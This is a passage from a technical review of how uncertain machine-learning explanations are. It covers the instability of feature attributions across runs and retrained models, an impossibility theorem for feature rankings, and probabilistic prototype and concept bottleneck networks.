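| BayesLIME | 0.862 | 0.971 |
| CXPlain | 0.546 | 0.069 |
| Random scores | 0.987 | 1.000 |

In this comparison, BayesLIME was much less repeatable than LIME. KernelSHAP was the most repeatable method on one dataset and almost random on the other, so calling an explainer "stable" means little without specifying the data and settings.

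CXPlain, which Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen introduced in 2019, also reports intervals. Madaan and colleagues describe its bootstrap version as running the attribution algorithm many times, taking the median attribution, and measuring uncertainty by the width of a confidence interval. Like BayesLIME's, these intervals measure the uncertainty of an explainer applied to one fixed model, so they leave out any change that would come from retraining the model.

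Disagreement between repeated runs implies error. The runs estimate the same quantity for the same model and input, so if one gives the crown 0.2 and another gives it 0.4, at least one of them is off by 0.1 or more. But runs that agree aren't necessarily accurate. Madaan and colleagues found that LIME's rankings hardly varied for some inputs, and they suggest that these "stable instances" could earn users' trust and serve scientific discovery. Given enough perturbations, however, LIME's runs would also agree closely on the crown and the wing.

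A large sample can nearly eliminate this kind of instability but leave most of the disagreement between explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured both on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, with 50 background records each time, 11% of the pairs were unstable. With 200 background records, 4% were. When they trained 20 different networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

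### Retrained models

Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can avoid this problem when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. They define three properties that a ranking could have:

- **Faithful:** it places feature j above feature k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
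- **Stable:** it is the same ranking for every model.
- **Complete:** for every two features, it places one above the other.

Now suppose there are two good models, f and f′, where j is more important in f and k is more important in f′. The proof takes four steps:

1. Assume that a ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it places either j above k or k above j. Say it places j above k.
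3. Because it is stable, it also places j above k for f′.
4. But k is more important than j in f′, so a faithful ranking must place k above j. This is a contradiction. If the ranking had placed k above j in step 2, model f would have produced the same contradiction.

The proof is not specific to SHAP, so it would also apply to the concept weights of a concept bottleneck model if equally good models rank two concepts differently.

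The theorem does not say how often this happens or how large the differences are. For that, Caraker and colleagues add axioms about particular types of model. Their most detailed results concern gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They assume that:

- a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it;
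- any feature in a group of correlated features can be the one that the first tree splits on first;
- with T trees and a correlation of ρ, that first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²).

Dividing one split count by the other shows that the first feature is expected to receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the others. At a correlation of 0.9, this is 5.26 times, even if the features are equally useful.

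A computer has checked the proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. This guarantees that the formula follows from the axioms, but real trees follow the axioms only loosely. In the researchers' tests with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, the ratio of split counts at a correlation of 0.9 was 1.99 for trees with one split, 1.30 for trees of depth three and 1.90 for trees of depth six. The supposedly constant ratio of attribution to splits also varied considerably between features. Caraker and colleagues describe the formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. The impossibility theorem does not depend on them, because it assumes only that good models disagree about the order.

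Models disagree about the order of correlated features mainly when the features are about equally important. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their importance ranking flipped 48% of the time across 50 XGBoost models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. A dataset of 32,581 loans had correlated features but no unstable pairs, for the same reason.

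Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A dataset counted as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed the majority's order for at least one pair. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

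This result is weaker than it sounds. The paper's introduction presents it as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey counted any correlated pair, including two features near the bottom of the ranking. Larger datasets also have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count. The researchers consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss a pair whose true rate is just above the threshold. But chance can also push the figure up. If 5% of all possible models reverse a pair, there is a 7.5% probability that at least 3 of 20 will do so, which is enough to cross the threshold. Among hundreds of such pairs, some are likely to cross it by chance.

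The amount of instability also depends on what varies during retraining. In the main breast cancer experiment, each random seed changed both the model and the records used to calculate the attributions, and 162 of the 435 pairs were unstable. Using the same records for every seed reduced the number to 102. With XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns turned off, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings because the seed no longer had any effect. Training on different subsets of the data, still without XGBoost's own sampling, made 45 pairs unstable.

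Explanations of retrained models can disagree without any of them being wrong, unlike explanations from repeated runs. One model may rely on perimeter and another on area, and an exact SHAP calculation would correctly rank the features differently for each. But it would be a mistake to conclude from one model that perimeter matters more than area for diagnosing cancer.

### Different types of model

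Retraining usually produces models of the same type, but a developer could also have chosen a different type. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP explanations across hypothesis classes, which are families of models such as decision trees or linear models. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is linear, on each of 24 datasets. It then compared the feature rankings from each pair of models, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, about 68% of cases on average.

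The rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The two models' top three features also differed in 76.8% of comparisons. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, the top feature was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for the logistic regression.

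The mathematics of the models explains part of this gap. In a linear model with weight wⱼ, the SHAP value of feature j is

φⱼ(x) = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

so the credit for one feature never depends on the value of another. A tree can learn that experience raises income more for people with more education, and the credit for experience then depends on education. Thackshanaramana argues that if the data contain such an interaction, the gap between the two types will persist however much data there is.

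This is compatible with the apparently conflicting result in *Can we Agree?*, where Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found that explanations from well-performing models gradually converged as the training sample grew. They used SHAP on five datasets and found high variability below 128 samples. Agreement can improve a great deal with more data and still level off before it is complete.

Two features of the 24-dataset study make its conclusion less certain. It counted models as agreeing when they predicted the same label, even if one gave that label a probability of 51% and another gave it 99%. The logistic regression was also less accurate on average, at 79.2% compared with 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree-based models, so some of the disagreement may reflect a weaker model rather than an equally good alternative.

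Thackshanaramana considers a controlled experiment the central evidence. With the same training data, XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average of 0.369. The experiment may simply have compared copies of the same XGBoost model, since Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost without random sampling produces the same rankings for every seed. It therefore shows that a large gap between model types remains when the training data are identical, but not that models of the same type agree. In another comparison, two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, only slightly above the 0.525 between linear and tree-based models.

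To identify which individual explanations are reliable, Thackshanaramana proposes an Explanation Reliability Score. For an input x and k models that predict the same label, it is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here φᵢ(x) is the list of attributions from model i, and ρ is the rank correlation. An explanation with a score above 0.7 is likely to be stable across model types, and one with a score from 0.5 to 0.7 is tentative. Below 0.5, no single model's explanation should count as definitive. The study tested the score by computing it from four models and comparing it with a fifth. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases where the score was above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases where it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without statistical guarantees and notes that the thresholds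 came from the same datasets as the test.

The score also depends on which models go into it. Four of the five models in the study were tree-based, so six of the ten pairs compared one tree-based model with another. If those six pairs had a correlation of 0.95 and the four pairs involving the logistic regression had a correlation of 0.35, the score would be 0.71, which counts as reliable even though every tree-based model disagrees substantially with the linear one. Adding more tree-based models would raise the score without resolving the disagreement.

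Even complete agreement between different models' explanations would not show that the reasons are correct. If every photograph of a woodpecker in the training data includes a tree trunk, models of every type may rely on the trunk. The explanations would agree and correctly describe the models, but they would mislead a birder who treated them as information about woodpeckers.

### Whether an average explains the deployed model

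Caraker and colleagues propose to deal with retraining by averaging the attributions of many models. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains M models independently and computes

φ̄ⱼ = (1/M) Σ φⱼ(fᵢ), summed over the M models

It then tests whether the average difference between two features is distinguishable from zero. If the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors, the method reports a tie.

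On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, features in the same group changed order 18.7% of the time with a single model and 3.7% of the time with an average over 25 models. Repeating SHAP on resampled data for one model did not help (18.8%), because the instability came from the model, not the explainer.

Some pairs of features need many more than 25 models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was 44.8% with one model, 29.8% with 25 and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artifact. The researchers had only 50 models, so if they drew them without repeats, every set of 50 was identical. Their formula gives a flip rate of about 14% with 50 models, and about 120 models would be needed to reduce it to 5%.

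A tie between features may also mean only that too few models were trained to separate them. With 50 models, the average importance was 0.940 for perimeter and 0.901 for area, which Caraker and colleagues treat as the true order. Whether the method reports a tie or a ranking can therefore depend on the number of models trained.

They describe DASH as giving up completeness to keep a ranking stable and faithful. This does not work under their own definition of "faithful". If the deployed model gives perimeter more importance than area, a faithful ranking must place perimeter first, so a tie is not faithful. No ranking, complete or not, can be both faithful and stable under this definition, because model f requires one order and f′ requires the other. Ties solve the problem only if "faithful" has the weaker meaning that the ranking never reverses the model's order. A tie meets this standard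 by leaving out the fact that the deployed model gives one feature more importance than the other.

This matters when the explanation is about a particular decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with 25 equally plausible models and five correlated income features. Of 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable main reason, and income features were tied in 12.3% of cases.

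But suppose the lender's deployed model relies on salary and almost ignores bonuses. An applicant who is told that salary and bonus were both responsible for the rejection might negotiate a larger bonus and reapply, with almost no effect on the model's decision. The average accurately describes what this training procedure tends to produce, which would be useful to a researcher studying which features predict default, but it does not explain why this model rejected this applicant. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, and they recommend showing that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, to people who are debugging it. They still recommend the averaged reasons for rejection notices, even though the applicant also needs to know what the deployed model did.

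A lender could remove the mismatch by also averaging the 25 models' predictions and basing decisions on the average. The SHAP values of the averaged score equal the averages of the individual models' signed SHAP values. DASH averages absolute values, which can give a different result. If a feature contributes +2 in one model and −2 in another, its average absolute contribution is 2, but it has no effect on the averaged score.

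## Prototypes treated as probability distributions

An average of many models' explanations may not describe the one model that makes the decision. A prototype network can avoid this mismatch by making the variation part of the model. Vadillo and colleagues' network, Prob-PSENN, stores a probability distribution over prototypes for each class instead of fixed prototypes. The prototypes it samples both determine the prediction and explain it. They also defined one score for aleatoric explanatory uncertainty and another for epistemic, which makes their work the most direct attempt to measure how uncertain a prototype explanation is.

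### One distribution per class

ProtoPNet compares patches of a photograph with stored patches. Prob-PSENN compares whole images, so a reader doesn't have to trust a box drawn around the matching part. An encoder e turns the image x into a list of numbers (20 or 40 in the main experiments), and a decoder turns any such list back into a picture. Each class i has one Gaussian distribution over these lists, with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. To classify an image, the network:

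1. draws one prototype rᵢ from each class's distribution, which gives ten prototypes for the ten handwritten digits;
2. computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype, dᵢ = ‖e(x) − rᵢ‖²;
3. turns the negative distances into probabilities with a softmax function, so the class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability;
4. repeats the first three steps with new sets of prototypes.

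The result is a whole distribution of distances for each class, and the decoder lets a reader look at the sampled prototypes behind them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the encoder produces a single number and that there are only two classes, the digits 4 and 9. The prototypes for 4 have the distribution N(−2, 1), a Gaussian with mean −2 and variance 1, and those for 9 have the distribution N(2, 1). Three draws for an image encoded as 0.5 could look like this:

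| Draw | Prototype for 4 | Prototype for 9 | Distance to 4 | Distance to 9 | Probability of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | 2.3 | 4.41 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | −2.9 | 1.1 | 11.56 | 0.36 | > 0.99 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 0.02 |

Every prototype in the table is within one standard deviation of its mean, yet the probability of a 9 ranges from 2% to over 99%. A network with its prototypes fixed at −2 and 2 would always give 98%.

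Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

L = τ₁L_NLL + τ₂L_REC + τ₃L_INT

- L_NLL is the usual classification loss, the negative log probability of the correct label, averaged over several sampled sets of prototypes.
- L_REC is the squared difference between each image and the decoder's reconstruction of it. It makes the decoded prototypes look like real images.
- L_INT is −log p(e(x)), where p is the prototype distribution of the image's own class. It is low when that distribution has a high density at the places where the encoder puts images of the class.

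In the experiments, the weights τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ were 1, 10 and 0.05. The encoder and decoder form a variational autoencoder, which adds a fourth term that keeps the encoded images close to a standard Gaussian.

### Scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The aleatoric score measures whether the image is about equally close to two classes. Let fᵢ be the density of the distances to the likeliest class i, and fⱼ the density for another class j. The score is the largest overlap between fᵢ and any other class's density:

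U_A(x) = max over j ≠ i of ∫ min(fᵢ(d), fⱼ(d)) dd

It is 1 when two classes have identical distance distributions and 0 when the distributions share no values.

The epistemic score measures whether the image is far from every class the network has learned. It converts the image's mean distance to the nearest class into a quantile, the share of that class's familiar images with a smaller mean distance. For a one-dimensional Gaussian prototype with mean μ and variance σ², the mean distance from an encoded image z is (z − μ)² + σ².

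The two-class example shows how the scores behave, provided that the encoded images of each digit follow the same distribution as its prototypes:

| Encoded image | Aleatoric score | Mean distance to nearest class | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, the center of the 9s | 0.06 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0, midway between the classes | 1.00 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 4, the far edge of the 9s | 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 20, far from both | 0.05 | 325 | nearly 1.00 |

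The last row shows why the epistemic score is useful. At 20, the squared distances are around 324 for the 9s and 484 for the 4s, so the softmax function gives "9" a probability of almost 100%. The aleatoric score is therefore low, even though the image is nothing like a 9.

The second row shows that the scores are not independent. The midpoint is ambiguous, but it is also farther from the mean of the 9s than about 95% of real 9s are, so both scores are high. This is partly reasonable because the network has rarely encountered images there, but a reader can't tell from a high epistemic score whether the problem is unfamiliarity alone. Vadillo and colleagues subtract the aleatoric score from the epistemic one when they map the regions with only epistemic uncertainty. In the example, this gives −0.05 at the midpoint and about 0.95 at 20. Both scores are high at the midpoint mainly when the classes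 are well separated. If the means were −0.5 and 0.5, the midpoint would still have an aleatoric score of 1, but an epistemic score of 0.38.

Neither score reflects how much the explanation varies within a class. Suppose the prototypes for 9 have a standard deviation of 3 and the prototypes for 4 are 100 units away. For an image at the exact center of the 9s, both scores are practically zero, but half of the sampled prototypes have a squared distance from the image below 4.1, and 5% have one above 34. The model could explain the prediction with a 9 that closely matches the image on one draw and a 9 in a very different style on the next. The full distribution of distances would show this variation.

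Vadillo and colleagues explain a prediction by sampling many prototypes and showing the four nearest to the image, along with the most distant one. The nearest ones get closer as more prototypes are sampled. For the image at 4 in the two-class example, about 11 of every 1,000 sampled prototypes for 9 would fall within 0.1 of it and look like excellent matches, even though the mean distance would be 5. Showing the most distant prototype and the distribution of distances limits this problem, but the four nearest prototypes are not typical of those that produced the prediction.

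### Results on digits, clothing and Japanese characters

The main experiments used small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (K-MNIST), and Vadillo and colleagues also tested color photographs of digits (SVHN). Prob-PSENN was about as accurate as a deterministic version with the same architecture, ten fixed prototypes and the same encoding of 40 numbers:

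| Dataset | Fixed prototypes | Prototype distributions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.42% | 99.38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.94% | 91.98% |
| K-MNIST | 96.79% | 96.61% |

A deterministic network from 2018 reached 91.1% on K-MNIST with ten prototypes. Since the matched deterministic version reached 96.79%, the improvement over the 2018 network comes from the rest of the architecture, not the distributions. On the color photographs, Prob-PSENN's accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 92.2% for the best of three deterministic prototype and concept networks. Its accuracy was 89% on handwritten letters and digits with 47 classes.

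To test the epistemic score, Vadillo and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and showed it images of clothing and Japanese characters. Almost all of these images had very high scores, while the scores of ordinary test digits were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any quantile produces an even spread on familiar data, so the high scores for unfamiliar images are the informative result. The test is easy because a shirt looks nothing like a digit. The score also picked out very unusual digits within MNIST, which is a more realistic use.

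They then discarded test images with an epistemic score above 0.99. The older deterministic network served as a separate check on whether those images were difficult:

| Dataset | Images discarded | Older network's error on discarded images | Older network's error on the rest | Prob-PSENN's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0% | 23.7% | 0.5% | 99.4%, 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.2% | 40.0% | 6.8% | 92.0%, 95.6% |
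| K-MNIST | 11.2% | 51.0% | 4.4% | 96.6%, 99.5% |

On K-MNIST, the discarded 11% of images account for about 59% of the older network's errors, so the score is a good warning sign even for errors by a network that didn't compute it. Discarding images by this score is also cautious, because the accuracy figures imply that Prob-PSENN would have classified about three-quarters of the discarded images correctly.

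The network discards more familiar images than it should, so its thresholds are poorly calibrated. About 1% of familiar images should score above the 0.99 quantile, but 3% to 11% of the test images did. At a threshold of 0.95, where the expected share is 5%, the network discarded 6.8% of MNIST, 17.5% of Fashion-MNIST and 19.8% of K-MNIST. This is probably because training pulls the training images toward their class's distribution, while test images from the same source end up somewhat farther away. Setting the quantiles with held-out images would probably fix the problem.

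These tests all use either errors in the predicted label or images from another dataset. They can't show whether the scores measure uncertainty about the explanation, because this network uses the same distances to produce both the label and the explanation. When two classes have overlapping distances, their probabilities also tend to be unstable, so the aleatoric score largely measures how ambiguous the label is. Testing for uncertainty about the explanation specifically would require examining the prototypes themselves. For example, researchers could train several networks on different samples of the data, decode their prototypes into pictures, and check whether the spread of one network's prototypes predicts how much the prototypes differ between networks.

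### What the width of a distribution represents

The spread would probably fail such a test, because it reflects variety among the images rather than epistemic uncertainty about which prototype is right given the data. L_INT fits each class's distribution to the encoded images of that class, so a class that people write in many styles gets a wide distribution.

Simple statistics separates the two. If the encoded 9s have a standard deviation of σ, then the best-fitting Gaussian also has a standard deviation of about σ, however many images there are. The uncertainty about the mean of the 9s is

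σ / √n

for n images. With σ = 1, the fitted distribution has a width of about 1 for both 100 and 10,000 images, but the uncertainty about the mean falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A distribution that represented only epistemic uncertainty would shrink in the same way.

In Prob-PSENN, the width reflects training as well as the data. The classification loss favors narrower distributions because a prototype drawn from the edge of a class can cause errors, as the third draw for the image at 0.5 did. The encoder can also move the images closer together or farther apart. These effects do not make the distribution a posterior over prototypes.

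Sampling from the distributions shows a reader some of the alternative sets of prototypes that a fixed network leaves out. But the sampled sets may not all classify equally well, so they are not a Rashomon set of the kind that Donnelly and colleagues search for.

The width is still useful for learning what kinds of 9 the network treats as typical. A sample of 20 decoded prototypes can show this range, which a single prototype can't. But a wide distribution isn't a sign that the network needs more training data, and a narrow one isn't a sign that retraining would produce the same prototypes.

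The epistemic score has a similar limitation because it measures the distance between an image and familiar images according to one trained encoder. Another encoder could place the same image much closer to them. Collecting similar images would often lower the score, as it should for epistemic uncertainty, but the score does not measure how much the encoder itself might change. Vadillo and colleagues leave a Bayesian treatment of the prototype distributions to future work. They also suggest placing distributions over the rest of the network's parameters, which could capture uncertainty about how the network encodes an image. Their current method was already difficult to use with long encodings, so they kept them relatively short.

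### Other networks with probabilistic prototypes

Several other prototype networks use distributions, but most use them to make the model more flexible or to produce richer pictures, without measuring uncertainty about the explanation.

*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyperPG, in which each prototype consists of a direction, a mean similarity μ and a standard deviation σ. To score an image patch, the network computes the cosine similarity between the patch and the direction (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways). The score is the density at that similarity of a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, cut off at −1 and 1.

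Two prototypes can both have μ = 0.9 but differ in their standard deviation, σ. If σ is 0.05, a patch with a similarity of 0.9 scores 8.2, and one with a similarity of 0.7 scores 0.003. If σ is 0.2, the scores are 2.9 and 1.75. The standard deviation therefore sets how far a patch's similarity can be from the expected value and still count as a match. A σ of 0.2 may reflect a confident estimate that the part varies a lot between birds, so it does not show that the network is uncertain about the prototype.

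On bird photographs with one encoder, Li and colleagues measured accuracies of 74.3% for HyperPG, 71.7% for cosine-similarity prototypes without a distribution, and 61.1% for ordinary Gaussian prototypes. On cars, the distribution made almost no difference (79.0% compared with 79.6%). With another encoder, their version of ProtoPNet's distance-based prototypes reached only 33.6% on birds, far below the 76% or more that ProtoPNet's developers reported for cropped photographs. Part of HyperPG's large advantage over ProtoPNet may therefore come from the training settings. Li and colleagues mention outlier detection and sampling from the distributions as possible future uses.

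In models like ProtoFlow, the distribution is meant for people to inspect. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) point out in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* that a single prototype of a blue jay doesn't show whether the network has learned the bird's color, its shape or the texture of its feathers. Their network, ProtoFlow, represents each class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and each Gaussian is a prototype. Its encoder is a normalizing flow, a network that can run exactly in reverse, so it can turn any point sampled from a prototype into an image without an approximate decoder.

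If the sampled pictures were all blue but varied in shape, a reader could reasonably guess that the prototype represents color. ProtoFlow can reduce uncertainty about what a prototype means in this way, though it doesn't quantify that uncertainty. The range of sampled pictures also depends on the training loss. Carmichael and colleagues added a term that pushes a class's prototypes apart to make them more diverse, so the distance between two prototypes partly reflects that choice.

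*ProtoGMVAE* (2026) fits the prototypes more closely to the data. Its prototypes are the components of a Gaussian mixture in a variational autoencoder, and the mixture approximates the distribution of the training images. The stated goals are accurate classification, diverse prototypes and a faithful representation of the training data. A distribution that shrank as the dataset grew would fail the last goal, because it would no longer represent the variety of the images.

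*Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (2023) comes closer to measuring uncertainty. Its network, MGProto, also represents each class as a Gaussian mixture. The density that the mixture assigns to the whole image is low for unfamiliar images. Like the epistemic score in Prob-PSENN, this density can flag an image at 20 in the two-class example even though the predicted class has a probability of nearly 100%. This warning concerns the input and doesn't show how reliable any particular prototype is as a reason. To display prototypes, MGProto replaces the means of the distributions with training patches, so readers don't see the distributions.

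Prototype distributions that do narrow with more data exist in few-shot learning, where a model must recognize a class from a handful of labeled examples. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, describe one such method, Stochastic Prototype Embeddings. It represents each example as a Gaussian and combines the examples into a prototype, giving more weight to those with a smaller variance. Under the standard formula for combining independent measurements, the variance v of the prototype satisfies

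1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₙ

If every example has a variance of 1, the prototype's variance is 0.2 with five examples and 0.02 with 50. Uncertainty about a prototype's location should shrink this way as examples are added. The formula doesn't guarantee that the variance is correct, because examples from the same hospital or camera are not independent. Le and colleagues warn that a separate evaluation is needed to establish whether a probabilistic prototype's spread is calibrated. They also classify this method as having no visual explanation, because its prototypes are points in the encoder's space that nobody can look at.

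More recent few-shot methods use the same vocabulary for different quantities. *Uncertainty-aware Prototype Learning with Variational Inference for Few-shot Point Cloud Segmentation* (2026) labels the parts of a three-dimensional scan. A small network predicts a mean and variance for each class prototype from the labeled examples, and at test time the method samples several prototypes and averages the results. The paper calls the predicted distribution the prior, and its "posterior" comes from the scan that the model is learning to label. The method does not require the variance to fall as the number of examples rises, and it uses the samples to improve the prediction, not to explain it.

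*DAUPNet* (2026), a few-shot method for dividing images into regions, pairs each prototype's mean with a score for how widely the features vary around it. The score affects only how much weight the examples get in training. The paper states that the score "is not a calibrated posterior variance", and the same caveat applies to most of the distributions in this literature.

Few methods both have a plausible measure of uncertainty and show their prototypes to people. Le and colleagues examined in detail 101 studies of prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 provided explicit explanations based on image parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

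A distance to a fixed prototype can also go by the name "uncertainty". *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives each class a prototype made of ones and zeros, which record the concepts that members of the class should have. For each concept k, it computes the difference between the predicted concept value ĉₖ and the prototype's value pₖ:

δₖ = |ĉₖ − pₖ|

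It interprets this difference, δ, as the uncertainty or mismatch that the concept introduces, but uncertainty and mismatch are different things. Suppose the woodpecker prototype has a 1 for "striped wing". A predicted value of 0.5 means that the model considers a striped wing and a plain one equally likely, and δ is 0.5. A predicted value of 0.01 means that the model is almost certain that the wing is plain, yet δ rises to 0.99. Since δ is highest when the model is most confident that the bird lacks a feature of the class, it measures the bird's mismatch with the class and not the model's uncertainty about the wing.

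## Uncertainty about whether a concept is present in an input

A probability of 0.6 for "striped wing" can come from a hidden wing or from too few training examples. Someone who sees only the 0.6 can't tell whether to photograph the bird from another angle or collect more training photographs. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes some methods for the separate problem of choosing which concepts a model should use, which compute a posterior over sets of concepts.

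One way to tell the causes apart is to apply the entropy decomposition to each concept separately, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) do in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several concept detectors independently and compare their probabilities. If two detectors both give a wing a probability of 0.60, the wing is probably hidden. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.25, the average is also 0.60, but the mutual information is 0.42 bits, which suggests that the wing is unfamiliar.

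They also trace uncertainty about the species back to single concepts. They set one concept to its average probability in every detector and recompute the mutual information for the species. If fixing "striped wing" lowers this from 0.30 to 0.05 bits, disagreement about the wing accounted for 0.25 bits.

On the bird photographs, detectors from different training runs agreed on 95.7% of their yes-or-no concept predictions. That figure may overstate their consistency, since detectors can easily agree that a bird lacks a rare attribute such as purple feathers. The method also requires training and running several full image networks, whereas most concept models with built-in uncertainty use only one.

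### Concepts as distributions

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept in a photograph as a Gaussian distribution over points in a 16-dimensional space. The space has two learned anchor points, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". For each concept, the model:

1. predicts the mean and the 16 variances of the Gaussian from the photograph;
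2. draws 50 points z from it and gives each one a probability, sigmoid(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖)), which is higher the closer z is to z⁺ (a is a learned positive number);
3. averages the 50 probabilities to get the probability that the concept is present;
4. reports the geometric mean of the 16 variances as the concept's uncertainty.

A linear layer then combines the points for all the concepts into one point for the whole photograph. The distances from that point to each species' anchor determine the species probabilities. Because the layer is linear, the combined point also has a Gaussian distribution. Its covariance is WᵀΣW, where Σ contains the concept variances and W contains the layer's weights. The determinant of this covariance matrix is the uncertainty of the species prediction.

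ProbCBM gives a probability and an uncertainty for each concept, and the two can conflict. Suppose the space has one dimension, the anchors are at −1 and 1, and two photographs both have a mean of 0. If their variances are 0.01 and 1, both get a probability of 0.5 by symmetry, but the second has 100 times the stated uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 doesn't indicate whether the wing is striped in either photograph, so a low variance is reassuring only if the probability is also close to 0 or 1. The two numbers agree in the examples that Kim and colleagues show, where photographs with hidden legs have wide distributions located between the anchors.

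The distributions have little effect on accuracy. ProbCBM identified the species in 68.0% of bird images, compared with 67.7% for a version that uses fixed points instead of distributions and 67.0% for an ordinary CBM. With larger images, it reached 71.8%, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary CBM and 75.9% for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector that can carry extra information about the species.

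Kim and colleagues tested ProbCBM's uncertainty estimates by covering a 64 × 64 pixel square at the center of each 299 × 299 bird photograph, less than 5% of its area, and counting the photographs for which uncertainty rose. ProbCBM's uncertainty rose for a larger share of the photographs than the entropy of the ordinary CBM or the concept embedding model did. The share was also larger than for an ordinary CBM with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

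A measure gets a perfect score on this test if it rises for every photograph with a gray square, whatever the square covers. But correct uncertainty sometimes falls when information disappears. Suppose a wing has faint markings that give "striped" a probability of 0.5, and so an entropy of 1 bit. If the square covers the wing and only 10% of birds have striped wings, the best estimate becomes 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The square also covers only the center of the photograph, so some concepts stay visible.

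Kim and colleagues sorted the bird photographs into ten equal groups by uncertainty, and accuracy on both concepts and species was lower in the more uncertain groups. They also covered the top half of one digit in images that each contain four digits, where every digit is a concept. In the examples they show, the uncertainty of the covered digit's concept rose significantly.

The bird labels limit what any of these models can learn about presence. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a woodpecker whose wing is behind a branch still has "striped wing" marked as present. A model trained on these labels learns to estimate whether the species has a striped wing, not whether one is visible. If the bird's head is enough to identify the species, the model can confidently predict a striped wing that is hidden, and the prediction will match the label.

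Kim and colleagues describe probabilistic embeddings as mainly a way to model uncertainty in the data. One trained network predicts all the variances, so the variances don't show how much the prediction would change after retraining. The network might assign a large variance to an unfamiliar kind of wing, but the method doesn't ensure this.

### Concepts that change together

ProbCBM describes each concept with its own distribution. If a birder corrects "yellow primary color" to "present", the model doesn't raise its probability for "yellow crown", although the two often occur together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) address this in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* by giving the logits of all the concepts a joint normal distribution:

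η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x))

Here η is the list of logits, μ(x) their means and Σ(x) their covariance matrix, whose off-diagonal entries show which concepts tend to rise and fall together. The network predicts μ(x) and Σ(x) for each photograph. A simpler version uses one matrix Σ for the whole dataset, so people can inspect it to see which concepts are related.

When a person corrects a set of concepts S, the model updates the other concepts, R, with the standard formulas for a conditional normal distribution:

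new mean of R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

new covariance of R = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

The person says only "present" or "absent", so the model has to set the new logits η′_S. Koh and colleagues had used the 95th percentile of a concept's training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". In a model with correlated concepts, this can move related concepts in the wrong direction. If the 95th percentile is 3 and the current logit is already 4, confirming that the bird is yellow would lower the logit to 3 and also lower the probability of a yellow crown.

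Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logits that make the person's answers most probable, subject to two conditions. Each logit must move in the direction of the answer, and together they must stay within the 99% confidence region of the predicted distribution:

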